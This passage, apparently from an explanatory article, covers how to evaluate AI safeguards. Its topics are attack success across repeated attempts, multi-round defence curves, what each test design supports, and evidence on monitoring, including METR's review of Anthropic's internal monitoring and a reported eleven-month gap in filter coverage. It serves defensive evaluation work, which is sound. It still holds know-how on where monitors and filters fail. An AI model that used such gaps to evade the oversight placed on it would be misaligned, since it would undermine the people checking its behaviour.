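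An operator can limit the number of attempts an attacker makes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, suspending the account after ten flagged attempts reduces the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 63% over 100 attempts to about 10%. This assumes that the detector flags the failed attempts and that the attacker can't easily open another account. Suspension doesn't help if the attacker can practise on a copy of the model elsewhere.

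A tester can directly measure the share of targets broken within one attempt, ten attempts, 100 attempts and so on, instead of guessing whether attempts are independent. The test should reproduce what happens between attempts, including any feedback the attacker receives and any suspension the operator imposes.

### A series of rounds

An average over many rounds can hide both a temporary failure and a steady decline. Here are invented attack success rates for three defences over ten rounds:

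| Defence | Rates by round | Average | Worst round | Rounds above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10% throughout | 10% | 10% | None |
| Interrupted | 2%, except 42% in rounds 5 and 6 | 10% | 42% | Two, then recovery |
| Declining | 1%, 3%, 5% and so on up to 19% | 10% | 19% | The last two, with no recovery |

An operator would probably prefer the steady defence, might accept the interrupted one if two bad rounds were tolerable, and should expect the declining one to get worse. The tester should therefore publish the whole curve, with the worst round and the recovery time. The tester should also state the limit that defines recovery, such as 15% in the table, and choose it before seeing the results. If a run ends before the rate falls back below the limit, its recovery time is unknown. Leaving such runs out would make the defence seem to recover faster than it does.

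Using the average also means assuming that attackers spread their attempts evenly across rounds. If they make 90% of their attempts during the interrupted defence's two bad rounds, 38% of all attempts succeed.

The worst round can also exaggerate a defence's failure, because it is picked after seeing the results. Picking the best comparator in hindsight exaggerates its quality in the same way. If a defence always lets through 10% of attacks and is tested in 20 rounds of 100 attacks each, its worst round will show about 16% on average, by chance alone. The tester can check for this by running the saved version of the defence from that round against fresh attacks of the same kind.

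A long series also contains less information than its length suggests. An updating defence carries its mistakes forward, so one bad round is likely to follow another. If neighbouring rounds have a correlation of $\rho$, which fades steadily with distance, $R$ rounds are worth roughly

$$R_{\text{eff}} \approx R\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 rounds are worth about five. If the rate varies from round to round with a standard deviation of five points, the standard error of the average is then about 2.2 points, and a tester who treated the rounds as independent would report 0.5.

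A safer method is to repeat the entire run with different attacks, different legitimate changes and a new random seed, and to count each run as one observation. With five runs whose averages have a standard deviation of four points, the 95% confidence interval is about five points either side of the mean. That may be too wide to separate two good defences, but it reflects the uncertainty better than an interval based on thousands of cases from a single run. Time-ordered tests have a similar problem when the tester moves the cut-off date forward a month at a time, because successive test periods share most of their data.

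### What each kind of test supports

| Test | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | The defence stops, or fails to stop, these attacks | It will stop other attacks | The version, any overlap with training data, the judge, false alarms and a confidence interval |
| Held-out datasets or attack types | It works on sources or attacks like the ones left out | It will keep up with later attacks or resist people trying to beat it | What the tester left out, what similar data stayed in, and the result for each dataset |
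| Order of time | A defence trained by a given date would have lasted this long against the recorded attacks | It would last as long in another period or against attacks nobody recorded | Several cut-off dates, the source of the dates, the share of attacks and the age of the underlying model |
| Many rounds with change on both sides | It adapts to these changes when it gets these labels | It will adapt as quickly in use | The curve, the worst round, the recovery time, the undefended result, any delay in the labels and the number of separate runs |
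| Adaptive attackers | If an attack succeeds, the defence has a usable weakness; if none does, attackers with these resources didn't find one | No weakness exists, or typical attackers will do as well | What the attackers knew, their feedback, attempts and effort, and the harmless tasks completed |

Very different scores for the same defence can all be correct. Meta SecAlign's three attack success rates, for example, ranged from 2% to 96%, and their average would not measure how often any particular attacker succeeds.

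An operator should first identify the claim that their decision depends on. Someone choosing between two versions of a shop chatbot's filter may need only a fixed benchmark and a good sample of customers' questions, but someone claiming that a filter will stop a determined expert needs an adaptive test.

### Whether any test predicts deployment

The table describes what conclusions each test can support in principle. To find out which test best predicts results in use, researchers would have to score many defences on several kinds of test, deploy them, and see which scores came closest to the deployed results. Nobody seems to have published such a study for AI defences. Anthropic has compared its filters' refusal rates on WildChat with those in production, but that comparison covers only harmless traffic. Detection rates are harder to check because nobody counts the attacks that pass unnoticed.

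*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) studies misbehaviour by models rather than the performance of defences. It forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by having it answer conversations recorded with an earlier one. In six of nine categories of disallowed content, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were closer to the production rates than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts were. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

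The method did less well in categories whose rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5. There, it outperformed the difficult prompts in only two of five cases and the previous model's production rate in only three of nine. Old results were a good guide while conditions stayed the same, as the closed-world assumption implies.

The study also separates two sources of error. Rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own production conversations shows how far the simulation differs from real use. Running it on the earlier model's conversations adds the effect of changes in what users ask. A company could test a filter the same way, first on stored traffic from the current month to check that the test reproduces the live alarm rate, then on traffic from six months ago to see how much the change in traffic matters.

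Outsiders usually can't make such comparisons, because companies decide what evidence to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, including sections on the monitoring's evaluations and limitations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards.

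The review is evidence that published results can be too favourable, though it doesn't measure by how much. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, ran no tests of the monitors themselves, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

Published reviews may leave out much of the evidence behind them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the pace of research rather than monitoring, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. This is a legitimate reason, but it still leaves outsiders with a selected sample.

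A defence can also fail in use because it isn't running. If a share $c$ of attacks passes through a detector, and the detector catches a share $D$ of those, the overall detection rate is $cD$. A filter that catches 95% of attacks in every test will catch only 85.5% in use if one attack in ten bypasses it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports such a lapse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage that the company hadn't noticed earlier and that no test of the classifier could have revealed. This is probably the same lapse.

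A company could measure both coverage and detection by planting attacks in its live traffic without telling the people who run the defence. If it planted 300 and the defence caught 240, the detection rate would be 80%, give or take 4.5 points. This rate would hold only for attacks like the planted ones, but it would reflect errors that laboratory tests leave out, such as a filter missing from one product or an alarm that nobody read. Every route into the system, including contractors' accounts, should receive some of the planted attacks. The company would also need to keep any harmful answers from reaching anyone.
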